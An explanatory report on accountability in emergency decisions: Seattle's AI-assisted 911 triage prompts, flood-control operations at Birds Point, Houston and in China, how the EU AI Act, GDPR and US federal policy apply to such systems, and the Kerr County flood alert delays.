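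In 2022 Seattle's fire department transferred Pamela Hogan, 71, to a nurse line run by its ambulance contractor, American Medical Response. She called 911 back several times but still waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, according to Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. Her estate alleged in a lawsuit that she died without receiving care.

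A repeat call can help only if the person who answers can still change the decision. The fire department exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from its time standards and stopped tracking them. Harold Scoggins, the fire chief, later told the city council that such calls "are now out of our system".

#### Birds Point, 2011

A flood that builds over several days can leave affected people time to go to court. The Birds Point–New Madrid floodway is about 130,000 acres of low farmland between two levees in south-eastern Missouri. Congress authorised it in 1928 to relieve the Mississippi in a great flood. To use it, engineers blow open the levee beside the river and let water into the fields, which lowers the river at Cairo, Illinois, and elsewhere. The government long ago bought the right to flood most of the land.

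Under the 1986 operating plan, the Corps could open the levee when the river stood at 61 feet on the Cairo gauge and was still rising. That trigger was about three feet below the top of Cairo's floodwall. In late April 2011, forecasters expected the river to pass that level, and Missouri went to court.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April | Missouri asks a federal court to stop the Corps |
| 29 April | Judge Stephen Limbaugh refuses |
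| 30 April | The appeals court refuses |
| 1 May | The Supreme Court refuses |
| 2 May | With the river above 61 feet, the commander orders the operation, and crews blow open the levee at about 10 p.m. |
| 3 and 5 May | Crews make openings further down to let the water drain out |

Missouri argued that the water would pick up farm chemicals, fuel and other pollutants, violating the state's clean water law. Illinois sided with the Corps. The judge found that the Corps had the authority to carry out the plan and had not acted arbitrarily. He ruled only on whether the operation was lawful. Congress and the Corps had settled decades earlier whether it was fair to flood Missouri farms to protect an Illinois town.

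Missouri's applications reached three levels of court in six days, but the state had government lawyers and several days' warning from the forecasts. A farmer who first heard of the plan that weekend would have had almost no chance of doing the same.

The trigger allowed the operation but did not start it automatically, so Major General Michael Walsh, president of the Mississippi River Commission, had to give the order. His crews needed many hours to pump liquid explosive into pipes in the levee, so he had to begin preparing before he knew whether he would use the explosive. On 2 May the forecast was for about 63 feet, and water was seeping up through the ground behind Cairo's defences, which can be a sign that a levee is weakening. He gave the order that evening.

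The river peaked at 61.72 feet at Cairo and fell by more than a foot within about a day. The Corps later concluded that the floodway had worked as intended and relieved the levees. The Corps was judging its own operation, but the gauge readings support its account of the river level. They can't show whether Cairo's defences would have failed without the operation.

About 200 people lived in the floodway. Many farmers planted soybeans that summer, but near the openings the water had cut deep gullies and spread sand over the fields. The flood also destroyed Pinhook, a village founded by Black farming families in the 1940s. Its residents later said they had received little official help to leave. With only a few dozen people, the village could hardly have brought its own court case in six days.

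### After the harm

A patient or relative can complain to the ambulance service, which can listen to the recording and check how staff handled the call. After some deaths there is also an inquest. In England and Wales, a coroner who finds a risk of further deaths must report the risk to an organisation that could reduce it, which then has 56 days to reply. The coroner can't order the organisation to change anything, and can't decide who should pay compensation.

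Auditors can look for patterns across thousands of calls, which a single family can't do. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia and Jones, 2022) examined the Seattle fire department's dispatch system, which recommends the units to send. Audits can be valuable when the people affected have no reason to suspect a problem. But an audit doesn't compensate anyone, and residents can't make an auditor start one.

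Some errors stay hidden from the people they affect until it is too late to object. A former manager at Seattle's 911 centre said he had warned that staff were flagging addresses as dangerous on possibly false information (Beekman, 2022, *Former Seattle 911 manager says he warned city about deadly dispatch problem*). In 2021, medics waited for a police escort outside the home of a man having a heart attack because of a flag about a previous tenant. The man could have asked for the flag's removal if he had known it existed. He died, and the city later paid his family $1.86 million.

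#### Addicks and Barker

Addicks and Barker are two reservoirs west of central Houston that stay dry except after heavy rain. When they were built in the 1940s, the government bought only part of the land that their water could cover. Developers later built houses on some of the rest. Their release rule, from a 2012 manual, worked roughly as follows:

- While a storm threatens flooding downstream, keep the gates closed.
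- Afterwards, release the water without letting Buffalo Bayou exceed 2,000 cubic feet per second at a gauge downstream.
- If the reservoirs rise past set levels, follow a schedule of larger releases to protect the dams, even if this floods people downstream.

All three parts of the rule applied during Hurricane Harvey in August 2017. While the gates were closed, water spread beyond the government's land and into homes upstream. Shortly after midnight on 28 August, the Corps began the larger releases, which eventually exceeded 13,000 cubic feet per second and flooded homes downstream. Keeping the gates closed longer would have spared some of those homes for a time, but put more water into homes upstream and raised the risk to the dams.

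Both groups sued for compensation. A federal law of 1928 protects the government from ordinary liability for flood damage, so they relied on the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Unlike the Wivenhoe claimants, who had to prove negligence, they could win even if the operators had followed the manual.

The upstream owners did better at first. In December 2019 Judge Charles Lettow found the government liable for flooding 13 test properties, chosen to guide the other claims. He reasoned that the dams' design made flooding of private land foreseeable. In October 2022 he awarded a total of roughly half a million dollars for six of the properties.

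A different judge, Loren Smith, dismissed the downstream claims in February 2020, holding that Texas law gave owners no right to perfect flood control in an extraordinary storm. In June 2022, about five years after the flood, an appeals court overturned his decision and sent the case back for a ruling on whether the releases had taken the owners' property.

The downstream owners also have a harder time arguing that the dams caused their flooding. The water upstream was there because the dams held it back, but the government could argue that the dams had first protected the downstream houses and that the bayou would have flooded many of them without the dams. The result depends partly on whether a court compares the releases with keeping the gates closed or with having no dams.

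Owners had six years to file a claim. Those who filed still had a long wait before a court could award them anything, and in the meantime they had to pay for repairs or live with the damage.

#### Flood storage areas in China

People in China's designated flood storage areas can get compensation without going to court. Officials deliberately flood these areas to protect cities and other places. Under rules issued in 2000 by the State Council, China's cabinet, the government pays residents a fixed share of their losses.

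| Loss | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Crops | 50–70% of average yearly output over the previous three years |
| Specialised livestock or fish farming, and commercial trees | 40–50%, on the same basis |
| Housing | 70% of flood damage |
| Farm machinery, working animals and main household goods | 50% of flood damage, with more generous terms for very small holdings |

Suppose a household loses all its crops, normally worth 10,000 yuan a year, along with household goods worth 8,000 yuan, and its house suffers 60,000 yuan of damage. It would receive between 51,000 and 53,000 yuan, about two-thirds of the total, without having to prove that anybody had made a mistake.

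Local officials register property in advance and post the assessed losses publicly, so residents can point out errors. Residents can influence the amount of compensation but not the decision to flood their land. The compensation rules exclude houses that break the area's safety plan, and machinery or goods that the owner could have moved after an evacuation order. They cover households but not companies, so a warehouse owner needs insurance or some other help.

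The remains of Typhoon Doksuri brought record rain to northern China in late July and early August 2023. Officials used seven flood storage areas in Hebei, the province around Beijing, and moved about 850,000 people out of them. The provincial party secretary, Ni Yuefeng, said that Hebei should serve as a moat for the capital. His remark angered many people online. In the city of Bazhou, residents protested that released floodwater, not rain, had ruined their homes.

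The cause of the flooding mattered for compensation as well as blame. The compensation rules apply when officials use a designated storage area, so a family whose home flooded just outside one might have to rely on ordinary disaster relief. The central government advanced 1 billion yuan for compensation that August. Payment under this system is much quicker than through the Houston litigation, but families still bear part of the cost of protecting other people and have little say in the matter.

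### Seattle's prompts

Seattle's review process did not cover software from Corti that affects which callers get an ambulance quickly. The software has monitored all the fire department's medical calls since December 2023. When it identifies a call as suitable for the nurse line, it displays a message on the dispatcher's screen suggesting a transfer.

*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the department did not tell callers about the software or hold a public review. The department also had not put the software through the surveillance ordinance's review process, even though the auditor's 2022 review shows that the city had already treated the fire department's older dispatch system as a surveillance technology. Drones did go through that process, although the department estimated that they would have flown on only about 1 percent of calls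 in 2025.

Some information about the software was public. Corti advertised its work in Seattle, and the city had included the company in a list of AI pilots, as Sundberg (2025) reported in *Harrell Pledges Seattle Will Be AI Leader, Plan Fuzzy on Details*. But the list described the pilot as complete while dispatchers were still receiving live prompts, so even someone who had read it would have had little reason to think that software was listening to their emergency call.

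#### The rise in diversions

In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50 percent increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department corrected this to 32 percent in May 2026, after The Seattle Times began asking about the software.

The 32 percent increase could mean that dispatchers had been sending ambulances to people who needed only advice, or that they are now transferring people who need an ambulance. To tell which, the department would have to know what happened to patients after the transfer, but it had no figures to share on whether the software improved outcomes. The city also doesn't track how long callers wait for an ambulance that a nurse has ordered.

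The increase was also measured by comparing periods, without a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of it. The department had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, but Sayre said in 2025 that dispatchers still used the nurse line at different rates. He still considered the system validated and wanted to extend it to more serious calls. This extension would be hard to justify without outcome data, since a wrong transfer could do more harm in those cases.

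#### The department's defence

The department's main defence is that dispatchers make every decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. It describes its use of the software as conservative and says that it doesn't put confidential patient information at risk. At a council hearing in September 2026, Scoggins added that the department has a limited number of vehicles and that calls are rising rapidly. This argument is serious because sending an ambulance to a minor case may delay one for a cardiac arrest.

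The dispatcher's authority matters, but it doesn't show that the prompts are safe. If Sayre was right that the prompts caused the increase, they changed many decisions that dispatchers were free to make differently. The department would need to show that those changes were good.

#### Developments since June 2026

American Medical Response settled the Hogan lawsuit in the summer. Hogan's case shows what can happen to a caller who goes to the nurse line but needs an ambulance. It isn't evidence that the prompts are dangerous, because she called before the department introduced them.

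At the September hearing, officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the software, but they gave no details. Scoggins acknowledged that the department wasn't tracking transferred calls, as KIRO 7 reported in *'Humans must be in the loop'* (2026). Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, wants the city to track those ambulance waits and perhaps set time limits. Other cities with nurse lines already do both. American Medical Response would have to agree to these changes because it signed a new five-year contract in 2025.

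More details of the 2019 internal warning emerged in November. The city technology officer who wrote it had recommended a plan for telling the public about the software, but the city apparently did almost nothing about her recommendations, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The mayor's office has promised an update in early 2027 on the city's uses of AI, according to NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI now used*, a partly machine-written summary.

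The department has been more open about another Corti product, which transcribes conversations between medics and patients. The department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) requires crews to tell patients who can respond about the software before starting it, and to leave it off if a patient refuses. These safeguards do not cover the prompts.

#### Why an unaware caller can't object to the software

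Suppose a caller waits three hours after a transfer to the nurse line and complains. A reviewer listens to the recording, decides the dispatcher misjudged the call, and arranges more training. If the software suggested the transfer and nobody checks, it will go on making the same suggestion to other dispatchers. The caller can contest the transfer but has no reason to ask whether the software processed an accent incorrectly or gave too much weight to a calm voice.

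Knowing about the software in general would help only a little. If the prompts caused the whole 32 percent increase, there are now 132 transfers for every 100 there would otherwise have been, so about 24 percent of transferred callers (32/132) were transferred because of the prompts. A civil court usually asks whether something more likely than not caused the harm, so this figure alone would not be enough to prove causation.

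A record of the individual call would be much stronger evidence. It should show whether a prompt appeared, what the dispatcher had already heard, and how quickly the transfer followed. The department would also need to keep the version of the software it used that day, because a later version might respond differently to the same recording. Callers and anyone investigating a complaint or a death should be able to get this record.

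Explaining the software at the start of every emergency call would take a few seconds that may matter, but the department could put a notice on its website and send a text message after each transfer without delaying anybody. Non-emergency lines nearby have gone further. In Kitsap County, the software that answers the phone introduces itself as an automated assistant, according to KIRO 7's *A bot named Ava is answering your non-emergency calls in Kitsap County* (2026). In Snohomish County, callers can ask for a person instead, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*.

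Letting 911 callers refuse the software would be harder, because the dispatcher would have to ask each of them during an emergency. Telling callers afterwards that software was used would at least let them challenge its part in the decision, since even a statutory right to an explanation is of little use to people who don't know it was involved.

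## What the law requires of these systems

The EU's AI Act lists emergency dispatch as a high-risk use but not flood control, so emergency callers in the EU will soon have more legal protection from dispatch software than people below a dam have from the software that recommends its releases. In the United States, a federal policy covers both uses but binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to a city's dispatch centre.

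### Emergency calls under the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, decides who gets them first, or triages emergency patients.

The examples of high-risk systems in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include a program that listens to a call and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening emergency, and one that flags urgent calls in a queue before anyone has answered them. The cardiac arrest software in Copenhagen did something close to the first. Both are high-risk even though a person makes the final decision, because the classification depends on what the system is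 for. Such software would therefore fall under the Act even if dispatchers made every decision, which is Seattle's main defence of its prompts.

According to the draft, a program that transcribes calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it doesn't classify the call. This distinction may be hard to maintain, since a vendor could highlight the words "not breathing" in red instead of showing an alert, and the dispatcher might react the same way.

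Providers, the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name, can also claim an exemption for a system that only does preparatory work and has no material influence on the decision. The Commission's example is a program that interprets weather data before a likely flood or wildfire to help a commander decide where to station crews and flood defences. The exemption never covers profiling, which includes using personal data to predict someone's health. The Swedish score predicts how ill a patient is from their age, gender and call notes, so it would almost certainly count as profiling.

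The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### Whether flood control is critical infrastructure

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It covers a dam or barrier system only if the system meets several conditions.

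The Act covers a system only if it is AI, meaning that it infers from its input how to produce an output. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A table of gate openings like the one at Ross River Dam would not count as AI, and the Maeslant barrier's closing rule probably wouldn't either. A machine-learning model that forecasts inflow or chooses releases would count. The Act may therefore cover the forecast but not the written rule that makes the decision binding.

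The system must also be a safety component. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire alarms in data centres. Software that closes a barrier fits this description badly, because an automatic barrier can't work without it.

The Commission's draft is narrower still. Under it, AI is a safety component only if it protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure itself, which excludes tools that only inform staff or improve efficiency. On this reading, a program that opens a spillway gate to stop water running over the dam could be a safety component, but a program that recommends releases to save water is not.

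An amendment in July 2026, shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), made this less clear. One new paragraph excludes AI used only for non-safety purposes such as optimising performance, but the next includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A faulty system that advises on water releases upstream of a city might well endanger both, even if an operator approves each release. The Commission published its draft before these changes.

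The sector is the biggest obstacle. Following an EU list of essential services, the Commission takes the "supply of water" to mean drinking water and waste water, which excludes flood protection. Electricity supply does include generation. The operator must also be a company or public body that its government has designated as critical under a separate directive, and it need not tell its software supplier about the designation.

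Suppose two identical dams use the same machine-learning program to open their gates in a flood. One belongs to a power company that its government has designated as critical, and the other belongs to a river authority that uses the dam only for flood control. The program could count as high-risk at the power company's dam but not at the river authority's, even though a failure at either would flood the same number of homes.

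The list in Annex III is exhaustive and refers to the supply of water, while a storm surge barrier keeps water out. One could still argue for a broader reading, because Recital 55 justifies point 2 on the ground that a failure could endanger life on a large scale, which is at least as true of a barrier as of a fire alarm in a data centre.

One of the Commission's examples seems to offer another argument, though a stretch, for bringing the Eastern Scheldt barrier's system under these rules. The example treats AI that links water levels to the management of locks as part of road traffic if the system protects roads. The barrier carries a road, and Rijkswaterstaat manages national roads as well as barriers, but the gates are there to protect the land behind them.

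The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls point 2 a "narrow gateway". The Commission could widen it by adding a use that poses as much risk as those already on the list. It would have to consider, among other things, whether people can opt out and whether the harm is reversible. People behind a flood barrier can't opt out of decisions about how it operates, and flood damage is hard to reverse.

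Point 5(d) usually does not cover flood forecasting either. It applies only if the system is meant to decide when or where to send emergency services, for example by ranking the streets for rescue teams to evacuate.

### The duties that matter here

The Act divides its duties between the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, such as an ambulance service). Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the provider must assess the system against the Act's requirements before selling it, or have an outside body do so, and then declare that it complies and register it.

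#### Risk, accuracy and records

Under Article 9, the provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them to an acceptable level, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions.

The Act sets no minimum level of performance, and the choice of measure matters. Software in Copenhagen recognised 85 percent of cardiac arrests, but about four in five of its alerts were false. A provider could truthfully state only the first figure, though a buyer would need both. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people, which could reveal that it works less well for callers with certain accents. Neither the Act nor the UK's clinical safety standards requires a trial of whether dispatchers make better decisions with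 the tool.

Technical standards should eventually make "appropriate" more precise, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline Parliament has since updated.

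Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, and the deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, though an inquest or lawsuit may start later. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, the Act specifies what the log must contain, including who checked the result. It doesn't do this for dispatch software, so a log could satisfy the Act without showing what the dispatcher had already heard when an alert appeared.

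#### Human oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system in a safe state. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These conditions resemble those that Sterz and colleagues propose for effective oversight, but the provider doesn't have to show that overrides improve decisions. The Swedish dispatchers' freedom to override their tool would satisfy this part of Article 14, although their overrides probably did harm. Green's objection to relying on human oversight therefore applies here too.

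Stopping in a safe state is also harder for a flood gate than for a ranking program. A dispatcher can turn off a score and go back to the ordinary list, but a flood gate stopped halfway may block ships without keeping out the sea. The provider of an AI system covered by point 2 would have to work out in advance which gate position is safe, and that position could change during a storm.

#### Impact assessment and explanation

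Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, public bodies and private companies providing public services must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment describes how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how they will handle complaints. They must then notify the national supervisory authority but don't need its approval.

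Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

If Seattle were in the EU, these rules would address much of the problem there, because callers would learn about the software and could ask what part it played in a transfer to the nurse line. They would still have no automatic right to the recording or to compensation.

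Systems under point 2 are exempt from both Article 27 and Article 86. If a power company's AI opened a dam's gates and flooded someone's home, the householder could not use Article 86 to find out why. These systems are registered nationally instead of in the EU's public database. Secrecy has some justification, because details of how a dam's controls work could help an attacker. But a company could explain a past release to the people it flooded without publishing its control software.

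The law may also have a gap for dispatch tools. Software that assesses patients may be a medical device, and the Commission's draft classifies some of these devices as high-risk under the Act's product-safety rules instead of Annex III. Article 27 applies only to systems that are high-risk because of Annex III, so an ambulance service might argue that it needn't assess such a tool. The right to an explanation is more likely to still apply, because Article 86 covers any high-risk system "listed in Annex III".

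### Which date applies

The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amending law, which took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products covered by EU safety law is now 2 August 2028.

An ambulance-ranking tool must comply from December 2027, or from August 2028 if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A dam system that falls within point 2 must comply from December 2027.

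If a system is already on the market or in use when the duties begin, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy). A public ambulance service that installed an Annex III tool in November 2027 could therefore have until 2030 to comply. Retraining the model without changing its design, as the Swedish researchers did, might not bring that deadline forward.

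### Why a nominal approval may not be enough

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to dispatch tools that use personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A long wait for an ambulance can be such an effect.

A service can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone approve its algorithm's decisions. European data protection authorities stated in 2018 guidance that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

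In the *SCHUFA* case, decided in December 2023, a German credit agency calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans. The agency argued that the banks made the decisions. The EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise people could lose the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR whenever one organisation calculated the score and another made the final decision. It's less certain how the ruling applies when one ambulance service does both.

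The compliance rate alone can't show whether an approval is real, since staff may agree with a tool because it is usually right. The Swedish dispatchers talked to the nurses who had taken the calls before choosing, so their decisions were probably not solely automated. Decisions might be considered solely automated if a dispatcher approved each recommendation within seconds without opening the call. Staff at the Welsh critical care desk feared that a list of proposed dispatches would lead to this kind of approval. Under the UK's version of the rule, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

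Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in some cases. If they use health data, either the patient must give explicit consent or a law must permit the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. There is no general exception for emergencies, and an unconscious patient can't consent. A service that wanted software alone to decide which patients should wait would therefore probably need a law permitting it.

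Article 22 of the GDPR mostly does not apply to the operation of dams and flood barriers. Water levels and forecasts are not personal data, so people whom a release of water might flood can't use the article to demand that a human make the decision.

### Federal policy in the United States

The main federal policy is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under it, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. AI that performs safety-critical functions in dams or emergency services is presumed to be high-impact, though an agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

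An agency must test high-impact AI before using it and write an impact assessment, which someone who did not help develop the system must review. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a fail-safe. It must also consult users and the public, and give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

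The memorandum matters most for the Corps of Engineers. If the Corps relied on a machine-learning model to choose releases at one of its dams, it would have to follow these rules. The water control manual would not count as AI, because the memorandum excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The words "where appropriate" could allow the Corps to deny an appeal when a flood is hours away.

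An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system. The officer must explain in writing why meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to the budget office, review it every year and publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots can also be exempt.

The memorandum applies to federal agencies, so it would cover a national park's dispatch centre but not Seattle's fire department, which belongs to the city. Sonoma Water, a local agency, could use machine learning to advise on releases at Lake Mendocino without following the memorandum. If the Corps based its releases mainly on that advice, however, the Corps would presumably have to follow it. A later administration can replace the policy, as this one replaced a memorandum from 2024.

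State laws can fill part of the gap. A Texas law from 2025 provides for minimum standards for AI that plays a controlling part in decisions about access to public services, including those of local governments. Montana's Right to Compute Act, also from 2025, requires a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure. Neither law applies in Seattle, where the closest equivalent is the city's surveillance ordinance.

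In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. He also asked for a proposed national law that would override many of them but leave states free to regulate their own use of AI. State rules for public dispatch centres are therefore less exposed to federal override than rules for private companies.

The ambulance tool and the dam adviser are assumed in the table to use machine learning and to leave the final decision to a person. The barrier closes automatically under a rule its engineers wrote.

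| | Ambulance-ranking tool | Dam-release adviser | Automatic barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk under point 5(d) | Usually outside; possibly point 2 if a designated water or power company uses it | Outside; adding machine learning would probably not bring it under point 2 |
| Start of high-risk duties | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for some medical devices; later for some existing systems | 2 December 2027 if point 2 applies | None |
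| Articles 27 and 86 | Both apply, with some doubt about Article 27 for medical devices | Neither applies | Neither applies |
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies if human approval is only nominal | Doesn't apply without personal data | Doesn't apply without personal data |
| M-25-21, if a US federal agency uses it | Presumed high-impact | Presumed high-impact if it performs a safety-critical function | Outside, because it only follows a written rule |
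| M-25-21, if a US city uses it | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |

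## How much time there is to deliberate

Many safeguards, from a second opinion to a court hearing, work only if there is time for them. In an emergency, that time is whatever remains after allowing for the warning and the physical work:

time for deliberation = forecast lead time − time to warn people − time to act physically.

Suppose forecasters give a dam operator 48 hours' notice of a storm. Warning and evacuating people downstream takes 12 hours, and lowering the lake, including the work on the gates, takes 26. That leaves 10 hours for checking the forecast, consulting other agencies and hearing objections. Missouri's court applications over the Birds Point floodway took six days, so a similar case would not finish in time.

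The 10 hours are what is left after the other steps are accounted for, so any error in the other figures changes them. If lowering the lake takes 10 percent longer than planned, the operator loses 2.6 hours, or about a quarter of the time for deliberation. If the storm arrives six hours early, only four hours are left. The 10 hours also start when the forecast comes out, so if it comes out at 11 p.m. and nobody reads it until 7 a.m., eight of them are gone.

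The formula assumes that the operator finishes the warning before starting to lower the lake. If the two could overlap by six hours, the operator would have 16 hours to deliberate instead of 10. But an overlap is safe only if the first releases are too small to endanger people who haven't been warned yet.

The time left to deliberate can also be negative. At Lake Mendocino, releasing the extra water that operators are allowed to keep can take about three days, so a 48-hour forecast would come a day too late even if nobody needed a warning. Operators there must either act on a longer, less certain forecast or follow a rule that keeps the space empty in advance.

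Ambulance dispatchers often have only a few minutes to decide, as in the Swedish trial, but even a few more seconds can help people catch a program's mistakes. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, describe an experiment in which people disagreed with 48 percent of a program's wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25.

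The value of those 15 seconds depends on how often the program is wrong. If it is wrong in 100 of 1,000 decisions, adding 15 seconds to every decision takes more than four hours in total and catches 19 more errors, or about 13 minutes per error. The experimenters therefore proposed giving people more time when the program's confidence is low and less when it is high. This would save time only if the program's confidence is a good guide to its errors. The figures also cover only wrong predictions, so they don't show whether people with more time reject more of the correct ones.

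### When waiting pays

Even an operator with hours to spare may lose by using them. Suppose that releasing water now costs 3 units, whether or not the storm comes. If the operator waits, the next forecast will confirm the storm with probability 0.4 and otherwise rule it out. Acting late on a confirmed storm costs L, which includes any flood damage that an earlier release would have prevented. If the forecast rules the storm out, the operator has lost nothing. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

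0.4 × L + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4L.

Waiting is cheaper only if 0.4L is below 3, so L must be below 7.5. If acting late costs 5, waiting costs 2 on average and is the better choice. If acting late costs 10, waiting costs 4 and the operator should release water now. A more likely storm leaves less room for waiting:

| Probability that the storm is confirmed | Waiting is cheaper if acting late costs less than |
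|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.75 |

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Waiting resolves the uncertainty completely, while there is still time to act.
- Acting now prevents the damage, so 3 units is its full cost.
- Waiting costs nothing in itself.
- The operator cares only about the average cost and counts a loss the same whoever bears it.

The first assumption is usually too generous. Suppose that L is 5, but the next forecast misses one real storm in ten, and an unexpected storm costs 20. It also gives a false alarm for one in five of the storms that never come, and each false alarm leads to an unnecessary release costing 3. Waiting now costs

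0.4 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20) + 0.6 × 0.2 × 3 = 2.96.

Waiting would save 1 unit compared with acting now if the forecast were perfect, but it saves only 0.04 with this forecast, even though it is still fairly good.

The last assumption matters too. A town that could not recover from one very bad flood may reasonably want an early release even when waiting is cheaper on average. If the release floods farmland to protect that town, it also shifts losses from the town to the farmers, which an average does not show.

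### Kerr County, July 2025

A phone alert does much less harm than a dam release, so there is seldom a good reason to delay one. Early on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded in Kerr County, Texas, and killed 119 people there, including 28 at Camp Mystic, a summer camp for girls. A former county official blamed delays to some alerts on the wait for authorization, according to CBS News' *Some Texas flood alerts were delayed as officials waited for authorization*.

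The most complete official timeline of the weather warnings comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). The table combines that timeline with the county's own alert, sent through CodeRED, a system that texts and calls people who have signed up.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 a.m. | The National Weather Service sends a flash flood warning to phones, radio and television |
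| About 3:00 | The river reaches flood stage at Hunt, a few miles below the camp |
| 3:39–3:43 | Forecasters fail to reach the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office by phone |
| 3:57 | First emergency call from Camp Mystic |
| 4:03 | Forecasters upgrade the warning to a flash flood emergency |
| 4:22 | A firefighter asks for a CodeRED alert |
| 4:23 | A sergeant approves it, according to the sheriff |
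| 4:40 or 5:01 | The county sends the alert |
| 5:10 | Last reading from the gauge at Hunt: 37.52 feet |
| 6:19 | Forecasters reach the emergency coordinator |

#### The approval

A firefighter asked the county to tell people in Hunt to find higher ground. KSAT's *Flood timeline* (2025) quotes a recording in which the dispatcher answered, "We have to get that approved with our supervisor." The need for human approval appears to have delayed a message that could have saved lives.

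The Kerr County sheriff, Larry Leitha, told state legislators that a sergeant gave approval after one minute and that the alert went out about 40 minutes later (The Texas Tribune, 2025). In Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025), he says the dispatchers were overwhelmed. The two on duty handled more than 600 calls in the first few hours, according to the journalist Ligon. On this account, approval took only one minute, and the rest of the delay occurred because nobody was free to send the message.

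The one-minute figure rests on the testimony of Sheriff Leitha, who was defending his own office. The time of the alert is also in doubt. According to records described in Texas Public Radio's *Texts among officials show confusion about missing campers during July 4 floods* (2026), the alert went out at 4:40 and reached 1,113 users. But The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials’ messages show lack of information* (2025) reports that Kerrville's police chief received a CodeRED warning about Hunt at 5:02, which is consistent with Leitha's time of 5:01.

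KSAT's *Kerr County leaders not ready to answer questions on delayed CodeRED alert* (2025) describes another message, at 5:34, as a notice that a flash flood warning was in effect. The National Weather Service had issued such a warning that minute, so the message was probably not the one the firefighter had requested.

If the sheriff's account is correct, removing the approval step would have saved little time, whichever time is right. The firefighter also made the request 25 minutes after the first call from Camp Mystic, so even an instant alert would have come too late for many people there, though it might have helped people elsewhere along the river.

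#### Missing data and missing officials

Forecasters lacked data on the river. The South Fork of the Guadalupe, where the camp stands, had no gauge upstream of Hunt. The Hunt gauge reported every 15 minutes, with a delay of six or seven minutes, so the latest available reading could be more than 20 minutes old. Forecasters also had no reports from the county, so they had to rely on radar and rain gauges when they declared the emergency at 4:03.

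The first warning gave Hunt about 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage, while the National Weather Service aims for an average of 65. Better data might have brought the later upgrade forward, but missing data can't explain why the county did so little with that time.

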